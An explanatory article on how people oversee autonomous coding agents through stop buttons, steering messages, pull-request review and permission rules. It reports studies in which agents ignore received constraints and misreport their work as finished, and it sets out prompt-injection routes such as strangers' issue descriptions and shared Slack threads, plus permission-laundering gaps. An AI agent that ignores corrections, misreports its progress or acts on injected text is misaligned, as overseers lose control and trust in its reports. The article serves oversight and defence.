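# Pull-request review, stop controls and mid-session correction as human oversight of autonomous coding agents

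## How a coding agent works and where people can intervene

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reading files, running commands and editing code until it finishes a software task. A person gives it the task, often as an issue (an entry in the project's list of bugs and requests), and the agent works alone for minutes or hours. It then proposes its changes to the people responsible for the code. They can send the agent corrections or stop it while it works, or reject the changes after reading them.

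It is hard to tell how much code now arrives this way, because most public counts measure something related but different. According to GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them*, a 2026 guide from the code-hosting platform, its automated reviewer has processed over 60 million reviews, and more than one in five code reviews on the platform involve an agent. These figures don't show how much code agents wrote, because an agent can also review a person's code. Cognition, which sells the agent Devin, gives a more direct count in *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* (2025). It reports that Devin has had hundreds of thousands of proposals merged, and that customers now merge 67% of what Devin proposes, up from 34% a year earlier. The percentages don't show how large or difficult the changes were.

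### The agent loop

The model only produces text. An ordinary program around it, called the harness, feeds that text back to the model, carries out the actions the text specifies, and determines when to finish. Anthropic describes its own product this way: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the cycle in Codex, the coding agent he works on at OpenAI. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the folder and its permissions, and the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which replies with either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a request for one action, such as printing a file or running the tests. The harness executes any tool call, adds the request and its output to the history, and sends the whole history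 back to the model. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until a reply contains no tool call. The harness then returns control to the user.

A command to delete a folder is only text until the harness runs it. Before running it, the harness can refuse or show the user a permission prompt for that single action. A written instruction, by contrast, is added to the history and influences what the model produces next. Codex labels each item in the history with a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) to indicate how much weight the item should have, but the label only makes compliance more likely and does not enforce it.

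Codex uses both methods for the same purpose. The harness sends the model a message describing the sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses a command can reach. The sandbox applies these restrictions whether or not the model's output follows them. But Bolin points out that the sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools that a user connects from other servers have to enforce their own limits.

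The history grows with every step, and each request repeats all of it. If each step adds about the same amount of text, the total that the harness sends over *n* steps grows roughly with *n*². The provider can reuse its earlier computation for the unchanged beginning of the prompt, so the computation needed to run the model grows only roughly linearly. However, this reuse doesn't free any space in the context window, the maximum amount of text that a model can take into account in one call, including its own output. When the history passes a set threshold, the harness replaces the older material with something shorter, a process called compaction. In Codex, the replacement includes an encrypted item, so the user cannot directly check whether an early instruction survived.

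A session is one run of an agent on one task. It has its own history and usually its own machine. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent gets a temporary environment for each session. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, each session has a hard limit of 59 minutes, after which it stops automatically.

### From branch to merge

Programmers keep a project in a repository, a folder that includes the full record of its past changes. The main branch is the version everyone shares, and a company usually builds its live product from it. To change something, a programmer or an agent starts a new branch, where they can work without affecting the main one. A commit is a saved step on a branch, with an author and a short explanation, and pushing a commit uploads it to the shared server. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* explains that each commit by Copilot's agent lists Copilot as the author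 and the person who started the task as co-author. The commit also links to the session log, so a reviewer can later see why a line changed.

The diff lists the lines that a change removes and adds. Here is a diff of a single line:

```
- balance = ledger.fetch(customer)
+ balance = cache.get(customer, max_age="10 min")
```

The old code read a customer's balance from the company's ledger every time, but the new code can use a saved copy up to ten minutes old.

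A pull request is a proposal to merge the commits on one branch into another, usually the main one. On its page, people read the diff, discuss it and record their approval or objections. The page also shows the results of continuous integration (CI), a set of tests and other checks that a server runs on proposed changes. CI normally starts automatically, but when the changes come from GitHub's own agent, by default a person must first click a button to approve the run, because CI jobs can have access to passwords and other secrets. An administrator can turn this requirement off. Merging adds the commits to the main branch, and in many companies it also triggers the release to customers.

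### Alice, Bob and the payments page

In a hypothetical example, Alice works for an online shop whose payments page loads slowly. She assigns an agent an issue asking it to speed up the page. The agent works for 40 minutes and opens a pull request, which Alice and her colleague Bob will review. The agent's changes include the line above, which makes the page much faster but may show a customer a balance that is ten minutes out of date.

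| Minute | What happens | Where a person can act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Alice assigns the issue; a session starts on a new branch | Alice can add instructions to the assignment |
| 0–12 | The agent reads the payments code and times the page | Alice can watch the log, send a correction or stop the session |
| 12–20 | The agent switches the balance to a saved copy, then runs the tests from minute 14 to minute 20 | A correction waits for the tests to finish; a stop can still end the session |
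| 20–40 | The agent makes further edits and pushes commits to its branch | Corrections and stops still work; a stop leaves the pushed commits in place |
| 40 | The agent opens the pull request and the session ends | Nothing remains to stop |
| After 40 | CI runs; Alice and Bob read the diff | Either can comment, ask for changes, approve or refuse |

GitHub's agent can open its pull request early and post progress there while it works, as Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* describes. The table simplifies this: Alice's agent waits until the end to open its pull request, which keeps working time and review time separate.

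Suppose Alice notices the saved balance at minute 15 and types "always read the balance from the ledger". This is a steering message, which changes a working agent's course without ending the session. On GitHub, Copilot takes up such a message only after it finishes its current tool call. Here that call is a six-minute test run already under way, so her message reaches the model at minute 20. Suppose instead that Bob had the same worry at minute 5 and wrote it as a comment on the original issue. The comment would appear on the public issue page, so he might think the agent had received it, but it would not reach the agent. GitHub passes on only the issue's title, its description and the comments that exist when the issue is assigned, and advises people to put anything later on the pull request.

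Alice could also press the stop button. That ends the run, but any commits the agent has already pushed stay on its branch, where somebody could later use them. From minute 40 the button has no effect. If Alice wants more work done, she can mention the agent in a comment on the pull request, which starts a new session.

### Gates, channels and three tests

Some of these controls are gates, which block an action until a stated condition holds. For example, the harness will not run the command until Alice answers the permission prompt. Others are channels, which only convey a message, such as the box where Alice types her correction and the comment thread on the pull request.

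Pull-request review can be a gate or a message, depending on the repository's settings. If the repository has branch protection, meaning platform rules that block a merge until certain conditions are met, and those rules require Bob's approval, he can keep the code out by withholding it. Without such a rule, his objection is a message that Alice may read and overrule. The pull-request page looks much the same in both cases. Alice's click on a stop button is also a message, but its effect is closer to a gate's because the software that receives it can end the agent's loop without further output from the model.

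Whichever kind a control is, it can fail in three places, and the same tests apply to all of them.

1. Does the person see the problem?
2. Does the intervention arrive in time?
3. Does it bind the agent?

On the first test, Alice has plenty of material, because the session log shows the agent's reasoning and the tools it used. But the switch to a saved balance is one edit among dozens. To catch it, she has to be watching when it appears and know why an old balance matters on this page. She may well be busy elsewhere, since GitHub describes a developer who can start a dozen agent sessions before lunch, and one person can hardly follow a dozen logs live.

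Whether an intervention comes in time depends on the harm. A stale balance hurts nobody until the code reaches customers, so Bob can catch it in review the next morning and lose only the agent's work. If the agent had run a command at minute 13 that altered the live payments database, even a careful review starting at minute 40 would have come 27 minutes too late.

The third test distinguishes Alice's message from her stop. After the message arrives, the model may follow it, follow it for the balance but save a copy of something equally sensitive, or follow it only for a while. The result depends on what the model generates, whereas a stop carried out by the harness or a refusal by the platform to merge takes effect regardless.

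The controls should not be ranked on that third test alone, because a gate can check that somebody has recorded a decision but not how they reached it. Bob's approval opens the merge whether he gives it after twenty seconds or an hour. Even the most binding controls therefore depend on a person's attention, which is the weakest part of the arrangement when sessions are long or numerous. Messages depend on the model's cooperation as well as that attention.

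### What developers document about user control

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the widest survey of such controls. It covers 30 widely used agents of all kinds, based on public information as of 31 December 2025. Twenty of them have a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four others, a phone-operating agent and three business-automation products, run autonomously with no documented stop option. None of these four is sold as a coding tool.

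Three of the indexed products are coding agents that run in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. The AI Agent Index's entries for them, *Claude Code*, *Codex* and *Gemini CLI* (Google's agent), all record that the user can pause or stop the agent at any time. All three agents also ask for permission before editing files or running commands, at least at first. Codex starts out read-only and asks about every edit or command. Once the user marks a folder as trusted, it edits files there freely and asks only before leaving the folder or running something outside the sandbox. Claude Code has an automatic approval mode in which it takes several steps without asking, and partly for that reason its entry places it as high as the fourth of five autonomy levels. At the fifth, the user only observes. A user who finds the prompts tedious can therefore quickly turn off most of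 them.

Developers disclose much less about whether their safeguards work. The Index has eight safety and evaluation fields for each of its 30 agents, and Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 fields. Developers disclose no internal safety results for 25 of the agents, and 23 have no public information on third-party testing. Developers disclose more about the coding agents than about most others. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight fields, and Codex has its own system card, a document in which the developer reports its safety tests. The annotators found no third-party testing for Gemini CLI.

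A field may be empty because a company never published its good practices. Filled fields are weaker evidence than they seem, because the annotators relied on documentation and demonstrations and ran no experiments. "At any time" therefore repeats a description of the stop control, and nobody measured how quickly an agent halts in the middle of a command. The Index also excludes agents that only write code, including GitHub Copilot, the product closest to the one in Alice's example.

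## Correcting an agent by message while it works

When Alice types "always read the balance from the ledger" at minute 15, the chat window passes her text to the harness, which holds it until just before its next request to the model, then adds it to the history as a new user message. The reply to that request is the first output the correction can influence. GitHub describes this process in the guide to its Copilot SDK, a kit for building other programs around the same agent, and calls delivery "best-effort". If the agent finishes its turn (everything it does in answer to one message) before the harness makes another request, the correction moves to the front of an ordinary queue and opens the next turn.

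At that point the line with the saved balance is still in the file. The model has to write an edit that removes the line and anything the agent has since built on it, and the harness has to apply that edit. So a correction can arrive late, not arrive at all, or arrive and change too little.

### Queue, steer, or stop and send

VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, offers three ways to message a busy agent, according to its *Reviewing and controlling agent changes*. "Add to queue" holds the message until the agent finishes its current response. "Steer with message" lets the current tool call finish and then gives the model the message. "Stop and send" cancels the current request and immediately sends the message as a new one. If Alice's agent had been running in VS Code, her choice of these options would have determined how much more work it did on the wrong assumption.

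| Alice's choice at minute 15 | When the model gets the correction | What happens to the work under way |
|---|---|---|
| Add to queue | Minute 40 | The tests finish, and 20 minutes of further edits follow |
| Steer with message | Minute 20 | The tests finish, then the agent changes course |
| Stop and send | Minute 15 | VS Code cancels the request |

None of the three choices removes the line the agent has already written. VS Code's *Get an agent back on track* warns that neither steering nor stopping undoes completed actions. Alice can restore a checkpoint, a saved state of the project's files, but this doesn't reverse terminal commands, deployments or changes to outside services. The guide recommends steering when the agent's current actions are safe but mistaken, and stopping when it is about to do something destructive. Alice has to judge which applies while the log is still updating,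 perhaps in a few seconds.

GitHub's cloud agent uses the middle option for Alice's message. GitHub doesn't offer steering for third-party coding agents on its platform, so Alice would have had to stop such an agent or wait for it to finish.

Pressing Enter also has different effects in different products. In VS Code, it steers the agent by default, while a program built with GitHub's SDK queues the message unless its developer specifies otherwise. GitHub's command-line version of Copilot has no separate queue and treats anything the user types during work as steering. On the coding platform Replit, users choose one default for conversations and another for projects. The coding agent Kiro delivers steering messages at the "next safe point" and combines waiting messages into one. Someone who switches between these tools could easily believe she has redirected an agent when she has only queued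 a message for after it finishes its current work.

GitHub advises keeping steering messages short and warns that sending several in quick succession can make the agent's work worse. GitHub suggests aborting the turn and starting again for a large change of direction.

### How long a message waits

A steering message has to wait for the current tool call, so the delay depends on how long tool calls last. Suppose the message arrives at a random moment while calls are running. A long call takes up more of the session than a short one, so the message is more likely to land in it, in proportion to its length. A message that lands in a call of length *L* waits *L*/2 on average. Putting these together gives

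expected wait = E[*L*²] / (2E[*L*])

where E stands for the average over all the calls.

Suppose a session consists of nine calls of 10 seconds and one test run of 600 seconds, and messages arrive at random times. The test run takes up 600 of the 690 seconds, so about 87% of messages arrive during it and wait 300 seconds on average. The other 13% wait 5 seconds on average. The expected wait is 36,090/138, or about 262 seconds. This is nearly four times the mean call length of 69 seconds, so estimating the wait as half the mean call length would be far too low.

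The formula squares each length, so the longest call determines almost the whole result. If the agent split the same tests into ten one-minute calls, the expected wait would drop to 27 seconds, although the tests would take just as long overall.

The formula leaves out the time the model spends generating text. According to GitHub's description, a message that arrives during generation is too late to be included in the request already under way, so it also has to wait for any tool call that results. The wait therefore depends on the whole cycle of generation and tool call. With 10 seconds of generation before each of the ten calls, the expected wait is about 238 seconds, slightly shorter than without generation time because the short cycles now make up more of the session.

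People don't send corrections at random moments, either. By the time Alice has read an edit, thought about it and typed a correction, the agent has often started testing the edit. If long test runs usually follow the edits that people object to, real waits are longer than the formula gives.

The agent makes no further edits during a test run, so Alice loses only five minutes. The delay matters much more when the long call is the mistake, such as a command that rewrites the payments database, because a steering message reaches the model only after the command has finished.

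### Threads, issues and review comments

Colleagues often write a correction wherever they are discussing the work, and other software then has to pass it to the agent. Linear's *Developing the Agent Interaction* describes this process in Linear, an issue tracker that works with agents from many companies. When a person adds a message to an existing agent session, Linear sends the agent's server an event marked "prompted". The document says developers should insert the message into the conversation history and act on it. The server must respond within five seconds, but its response confirms only that the event arrived. The agent's developer decides whether the message steers the current turn or waits for the next one.

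A review comment that starts a new session on GitHub doesn't have to wait for a tool call, but by the time the reviewer writes it, the agent may have done a lot of work that depends on the mistake.

Cognition's *Devin's Slack Etiquette* explains how Devin handles threads in Slack, the workplace chat service, where most messages are people talking to each other. The harness selects which messages to show the model and attaches a note to each one about whether to reply. An early version asked the model to consider whether the person might be talking to someone else, and to contribute only if needed. According to Cognition, this left the model to judge doubtful cases, and a model trained to answer questions tends to reply in them. Devin's current instructions make silence the default and treat one unnecessary reply as worse than any number of skipped messages. The harness also used to require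 a report before a session could go to sleep, but Cognition changed it so that Devin can finish without replying.

Devin can also watch a whole channel for new problems. In the first version of this feature, a dozen messages about one unreliable deployment started a dozen investigations. Now a single long-running agent keeps a list of open issues and decides whether each new message is a new problem, a symptom of a known one or nothing to act on.

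In Cognition's example, a user asks Devin to fix titles that a web page cuts off. A colleague adds, without addressing Devin, that the page should look good on mobile too, and the finished pull request covers mobile. However, Cognition doesn't report how often Devin misses a correction, and its rule of silence makes misses harder to notice. Suppose Bob writes "won't customers see old balances?" in the thread, which could be a question for Alice or a correction for the agent. If Devin doesn't reply, Bob can't tell from the thread whether it took his point into account or ignored it.

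In watched channels, Devin adds an eyes emoji to every message it picks up, but it does so before any model has processed the message, so the emoji doesn't show that a model has read it. The harness also treats "stop", "be quiet" and "shut up" as commands to mute the thread. Devin then receives nothing more from the thread until someone mentions it by name. If a colleague writes "stop" and then explains what went wrong, Devin may not receive the explanation.

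### Corrections that arrive and still fail

Late delivery is probably a smaller problem than agents not following instructions they have received. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, and kept 16,118 episodes after a second check. In 38% of these, the agent had broken an explicit constraint, and about three-quarters of those cases were attributed to the agent not following an instruction it had clearly received. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had repeatedly told them not to.

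The episodes seem reliable, since two experts reviewed 200 of them and accepted 93%. The causes are less certain, since the model's choice of cause matched the experts' only 72% of the time on a sample of 100.

A short correction is easy to misread. In 27% of the episodes, the agent had misunderstood what the developer wanted, often because the request was incomplete. For example, an agent took "pagination" to mean endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages. Alice's message is incomplete in a similar way. The agent might apply "always" to every page in the shop, or restore the ledger call only where she was looking and keep using the saved copy for receipts.

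*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that acknowledged a correction without fully applying it. The agent was using a map website to compare walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip should start from a place called Randyland. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the route form, so it reported times for the wrong trip. A coding agent could similarly restore the ledger call but keep a total it had already calculated from the saved balance.

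The example comes from InterruptBench, a test of how agents handle changed requests on 165 web-browsing tasks. For each task, a language model wrote an incomplete or mistaken first request and a later message that completed or corrected it, and the researchers reviewed them all by hand. They first counted the steps each agent took when given only the first request, then ran the task again and sent the later message 60% of the way through that number of steps. They tested six models from 2025, which newer models have since surpassed.

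When the later message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 did best, completing 55% of the tasks, while the three open-weight models completed between 23% and 30%. Most of the gains came within about ten actions of the message. When the message corrected a mistake, Opus again completed just over half of the tasks, while runs that never received the correction almost always failed.

So the messages clearly helped, but the test doesn't show how much performance the agents lost by getting the information late, because the agents in the comparison runs never got it at all. An agent that had the full request from the start would also have failed some of these tasks. The messages seldom did harm. In the runs where the message added a requirement, no model failed more than five tasks that it had completed without the message.

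Zou and colleagues also supplied the missing information in up to three separate messages. Opus's success rate rose from 5% with no messages to 42% with three. DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the open-weight models, slipped from 21.2% with two messages to 20.6% with three, a difference of one task out of 165. The researchers suggest that later updates can interfere with earlier ones. That may be true, but a one-task difference is weak evidence for it. They also cite a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, which found severe drops in performance when users changed a problem while a model was still reasoning about it.

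These were not coding tasks, but other tests cover corrections to coding agents. *SWE-Together* (2026) builds its tasks from coding sessions that developers have released, and a simulated user takes part in each task. The code-editor company Cursor also evaluates how its model handles interruptions and feedback during a run, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). A simulated user is a fair substitute only if it objects when a real user would. The user study for *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) therefore uses a language model to check whether real people's messages correct, reject, interrupt or redirect the agent's work.

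Alice's correction also conflicts with the task she originally set. Her issue asks for a faster page, and reading the ledger every time makes the page slower. Both instructions are in the history, and every timing result the agent collects shows that the saved copy is faster. It is hard to say how often an original task outweighs a correction in this way. The closest category in Tang and colleagues' study is an agent's default behaviour overriding an explicit constraint, which accounts for 2.4% of episodes. They couldn't determine the cause in another 27%.

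An agent can follow a correction at first and lose it later, because compaction may leave an early message out of the history. Tang and colleagues attribute 4.3% of episodes to lost context, including cases where the agent deleted something the developer had asked it to keep. That category covers any earlier decision the agent failed to carry forward, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of compaction. Most of the sessions were also short, with a median of three user messages in code editors and five on the command line, so many of them probably never filled the context window. The risk is likely to be greater in sessions that run for hours.

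VS Code lets a user start compaction manually and list facts that the summary should keep, so Alice could include the ledger rule. In Codex, she can't check whether the rule survived, but she can repeat it after compaction if she notices that compaction has happened.

The agent's own report isn't a reliable check. In 23% of episodes the agent misreported the state of its work, usually by claiming success too early. In more than a quarter of those cases, the agent also broke a constraint, reporting that it had met a developer's condition when the log showed it hadn't. If the agent replies that it now reads the balance from the ledger, Alice still needs to look at the diff.

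Session logs don't show how often corrections succeed. Tang and colleagues found that 91% of visible resolutions came after the developer pushed back, and that the agent fixed the problem unprompted in only 3%. But they could see a resolution in just 1,504 episodes, about 9% of the total. Developers are more likely to report a failure than to confirm a repair, so the other episodes may or may not have ended in a repair. The 91% therefore doesn't measure how often pushing back works.

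The number of these episodes per user message declined between February 2025 and April 2026. Broken constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them, while faulty code made up a shrinking share. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more than obedience to a developer's constraints, because working code is easier to test for.

### Corrections that outlast the session

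Alice's message applies only to the session she sent it in. If she assigns an issue about the checkout page the next day, the new session has its own history and the agent may well save the balance again. In VS Code, a new chat doesn't inherit the history of other chats, but custom instructions and persistent memory still apply. Custom instructions are standing rules that the harness adds to the prompt, often from a file in the repository. Persistent memory is notes the software keeps between sessions. Linear has a similar "guidance" field, which a company or team fills in once and Linear sends to the agent at the start of each session.

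To make the ledger rule last, Alice has to copy it from the chat into one of these places. It then reaches sessions she never watches, including those her colleagues start. The rule is still only text, so the model can misread it or fail to follow it, as before. If the shop later moves its balances to a different system, the rule will be wrong, and every new session will start with it until somebody deletes it.

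Problems tend to recur from one session to the next. Tang and colleagues found that after a session with pushback, the next session in the same repository included pushback 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without it. This pattern could arise because corrections don't carry over, because the codebase is difficult, or because some developers complain more than most.

### Interruptions as a measure of oversight

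People who interrupt an agent more often may be supervising it more closely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some support for this from Claude Code usage data. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rise, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance, whereas experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong.

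Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also asks for approval of each action by default, so new users start out supervising that way whether or not they would have chosen it. Users with 750 sessions are also unusual, because they must have averaged about five sessions a day. The data cover only those who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later.

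Users often interrupt an agent for reasons other than correcting it. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in another 5%, changing the requirements. In 17%, Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Other users stopped the agent because they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

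Fewer interventions can also seem like a good sign. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic takes this to mean that users needed to intervene less. That's plausible, but if it's true, the number of interventions alone can't show how good the oversight is.

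Judging that requires knowing how many turns needed a correction. Suppose 5% of a new user's turns go wrong, and 20% of an experienced user's turns because she sets harder tasks. With interruption rates of 5% and 9%, the new user could have caught every mistake, while the experienced user caught fewer than half. Anthropic's figures are compatible with this and with the opposite case, in which the experienced user catches a larger share of mistakes.

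*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial test. It covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. (Tang and colleagues used about 5,800 sessions from an earlier release, so the two studies overlap.) In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after about 46%. Developers therefore objected after the agent had finished a turn roughly ten times as often as they interrupted it.

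The rate of pushback was about the same whether the agent wrote virtually all of the committed code or only part of it. But an automatic scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote virtually all of the code, compared with 0.15 when a person and the agent both contributed. Similar rates of pushback therefore don't guarantee similarly secure code, though the projects may also have differed in other ways.

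The agent can also start the exchange by stopping to ask a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code does this more often than people interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of these stops and asked for approval before acting in 11%. But Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, slightly less often than users interrupted it. The two studies cover different users and may count questions differently, so it's unclear which rate is more typical.

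These questions are useful, but I wouldn't expect the agent to ask one in Alice's case. The saved balance meets the requirements in the issue and passes the tests, so nothing in the work gives the agent a reason to doubt it. Anthropic also warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

The user's knowledge probably matters more than how often she intervenes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which people made around 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Reading the balance from a saved copy is a decision about how, and someone who doesn't understand the payments page would have little reason to question it. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those with expert users ended in verified success, compared with 4%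 of those with novices. The experts also checked in less often, with each message setting off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. But the comparison is somewhat circular, because Claude rated both expertise and success from the transcripts, and one sign of expertise was that the user tended to correct Claude.

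## Who may instruct the agent through issues, comments and chat

Suppose three people write to Alice's agent about the payments page. Alice, who set the task, tells it not to change the database schema (the tables and columns that store the shop's data). Bob, a colleague, makes a reasonable request in the same thread for a new column to record the time of each balance update. A stranger with no connection to the shop comments on the public issue page that the agent should change a configuration setting. All three requests reach the model as text unless software removes some of them first.

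The same text can include an error log that Bob pasted and nobody meant as an instruction. According to GitHub's *Application card*, Copilot's agent combines the task from an issue, comment or chat message with other context into one prompt. Role labels don't help much here, because Alice and Bob are both users. Anthropic's three categories of "principals" whom Claude serves (Anthropic itself, operators who build products on its models, and end users) don't separate Alice from Bob either. *How GitHub's agentic security principles make our AI agents as secure* (Zhade, 2025) lists as one of three main risks of GitHub's agents that it may be unclear under whose direction an agent should operate.

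### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing text where a model will read it in order to make the model act against the wishes of the people it works for. Any channel that carries colleagues' corrections can also carry injected text, and defences against injection can block real corrections.

Anthropic warns developers that Claude treats text in tool results as untrusted data, so it may ignore their own instructions there or flag them as a possible injection. It advises developers to send instructions as user messages. If Alice writes her schema rule in a comment and the agent fetches the page with a tool, her rule arrives in the same way as the stranger's request, and the model may disregard both.

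Another defence is to mark which text is material and which is instruction. The code-hosting platform GitLab puts code or job logs inside tags in several of its AI features, according to its *Prompt guardrails*. Like Codex's role labels, the tags influence the model but don't guarantee its behaviour.

Models resist prompt injection fairly well. The documentation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, cites a 2026 public contest with 272,000 attacks across 41 scenarios. The success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both 2025 models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user, so harmful actions may have been more common than these figures suggest.

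Even a low success rate is a problem if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.005 and *n* = 200, that is about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from failures could do better.

Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Tag* reports a more encouraging result for Claude Tag, the agent that Anthropic released for Slack channels in June 2026. The company planted malicious instructions in Slack messages, GitHub issues and repository documents, and Claude refused to follow any of them. But it would take about 600 independent refusals in a row to show with 95% confidence that such attacks succeed less than 0.5% of the time.

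### Write access on GitHub

According to GitHub, only people with write access to a repository, meaning permission to change its contents, can set Copilot's agent to work there. Comments from anyone else never reach the agent. GitHub also filters out hidden characters and text in HTML comments, which readers of the page wouldn't see.

This checks who sent a message, but not who wrote the words in it. If Bob copies the stranger's suggestion into his own comment, the agent receives it as Bob's. Issue descriptions are a larger gap, because GitHub's rule about outsiders covers only comments. The agent also receives the description of any issue assigned to it, and on a public repository a stranger may have written it. A colleague who assigns the issue without reading it closely passes on any instructions the stranger put there.

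Automations start the agent on a schedule or after an event, without even that colleague's involvement. By default, they ignore events from users without write access. An owner can change this setting, and strangers' text may then enter the prompt. To address this, GitHub has the person who creates an automation choose exactly which tools it can use.

People can also start Copilot's agent from Slack, Teams, Linear, Jira or Azure Boards. An agent started from one of these services can only create a pull request directly, so the person can't revise a plan with it before the pull request exists.

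GitLab's design guide for its own agents calls for an agent to mention the person who triggered it in its opening comment, and later anyone whose review it needs. The guide also calls for clear points where people can intervene, but it has no rule on whose instructions the agent should follow.

### Linked accounts and shared channels

A Slack account identifies a user in the company's workspace but does not determine what that user may do in its repositories. Products that take instructions from Slack therefore have to link the user's Slack account to their repository account or give the agent an identity of its own.

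Anthropic's *Claude Code in Slack* describes the first approach. Alice links her Slack account to her Claude account and connects her Claude account to GitHub. When she mentions Claude in a thread, the session runs under her account and can reach only repositories she has connected. But Claude reads every message in the thread for context, and Anthropic warns that it "may follow directions from other messages". So Bob could influence a session that has Alice's permissions, even if he never linked an account. Anthropic advises people to use the product only in conversations they trust.

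Devin also requires each person who uses it from Slack to link a profile, normally with the same email address in both services. A session can sync with a Slack thread, so that replies there reach Devin. Devin can also move a session into a "code channel", a Slack channel for that session alone, where every message reaches Devin without a mention. Replies in the old thread then no longer reach it. Cognition's Slack guide doesn't specify what happens to a reply from somebody with no linked profile, or which instruction Devin follows when two people disagree.

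Claude Tag gives the agent its own identity. In a channel, the agent uses service accounts that an administrator sets up for it and that belong to no individual employee. By default, anyone in the channel can start a session, and Anthropic's *How it works* says anyone there can also steer one that a colleague started. Anthropic's *Agent identity* says that what Claude can do "never changes based on who asked."

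Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) defends this choice by arguing that when several people steer the agent, no one person's permissions would be right every time. Using one person's credentials in a shared channel could also expose their private documents to everyone else. But the post acknowledges that a member who can't open a repository can ask Claude to read it if the channel has access.

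The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, calls this "authorization laundering". It is a case of the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its powers on behalf of someone who lacks them. In the Alliance's example, a product manager triggers a deployment rollback that she couldn't run herself. The Alliance recommends checking the requester's permissions as well as the channel's. Anthropic plans to add such a check. Until then, administrators can limit a channel's access to what its least-privileged member may use, though this could leave Claude with too little access to do the engineers' work. Smaller channels would reduce that problem.

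Administrators can also restrict who may use Claude Tag, and on the Enterprise plan they can do so by role. According to Anthropic's *Restrict access*, if a restricted member replies in a colleague's thread, Claude still receives the reply, marked to show that the sender can't use Claude Tag. Claude may read the reply as context but doesn't act on it. Because the model still sees the text, this protection may depend partly on the model following the mark. Pluto Security's *Securing Claude Tag* cautions that written instructions to the agent are not an enforced guardrail. Administrators also can't list who may instruct Claude in a particular channel, so Alice couldn't reserve the payments channel's agent for herself and Bob.

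Anyone in a channel can also correct or remove Claude's saved notes, and Claude reads workspace notes saved from public channels in every other channel. A colleague could therefore delete Alice's ledger rule, or add a mistaken convention that affects teams who never saw the conversation.

### Three requests, one session

In Slack, the stranger would be either a guest, such as a contractor, or someone from another company in a shared channel. In this example, Alice and Bob both have whatever access the product requires.

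| Product | Bob's request for a column | The stranger's request | What the model has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot's agent | Reaches the agent if Bob makes it on the pull request | Blocked if it is a comment | Whether to follow Alice or Bob |
| Claude Code in Slack | Read as context if it is in the thread when Alice mentions Claude | Also read as context | Which directions in the thread to follow |
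| Devin | Reaches the agent in a synced thread | No stated rule for someone without a linked profile | Whether to follow Alice or Bob, and possibly the stranger |
| Claude Tag | Counts as a request by default | Claude is off by default in channels with outsiders; if an administrator allows them, it can count as a request | Whether to follow Alice or Bob, and the stranger if allowed |
| GitLab's agents | No rule in the design guide | No rule in the design guide | Any conflict among the requests that reach it |

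The documented rules cover the stranger's case much better than Bob's. None of them ranks Alice's instruction above his, although she set the task. The model might follow the most recent message, or take Alice's rule to cover Bob's request. It could also stop and ask, which would be best here because Alice may not have known that a column was needed.

If Bob adds "Alice is fine with this", the software can confirm that the message came from Bob's account, but not that Alice agreed. A cautious agent would still ask Alice before adding the column, while a more compliant one might add it without asking.

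If Bob changes his mind, deleting his reply in Claude Tag doesn't withdraw the request, because Claude isn't notified of the deletion and keeps the version it has read. If he edits the message instead, Claude receives a note with the old and new wording. Anthropic advises people to state the change in a new reply. Otherwise, Alice could find no trace of Bob's request in the thread and not know why the agent added a column.

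### Who is responsible when several people steer

Under Linear's *Agent Interaction Guidelines (AIG)*, an agent can carry out a delegated task, but final responsibility should always remain with a human. Linear's interface reflects this by still showing a responsible person on an issue after someone delegates it to an agent.

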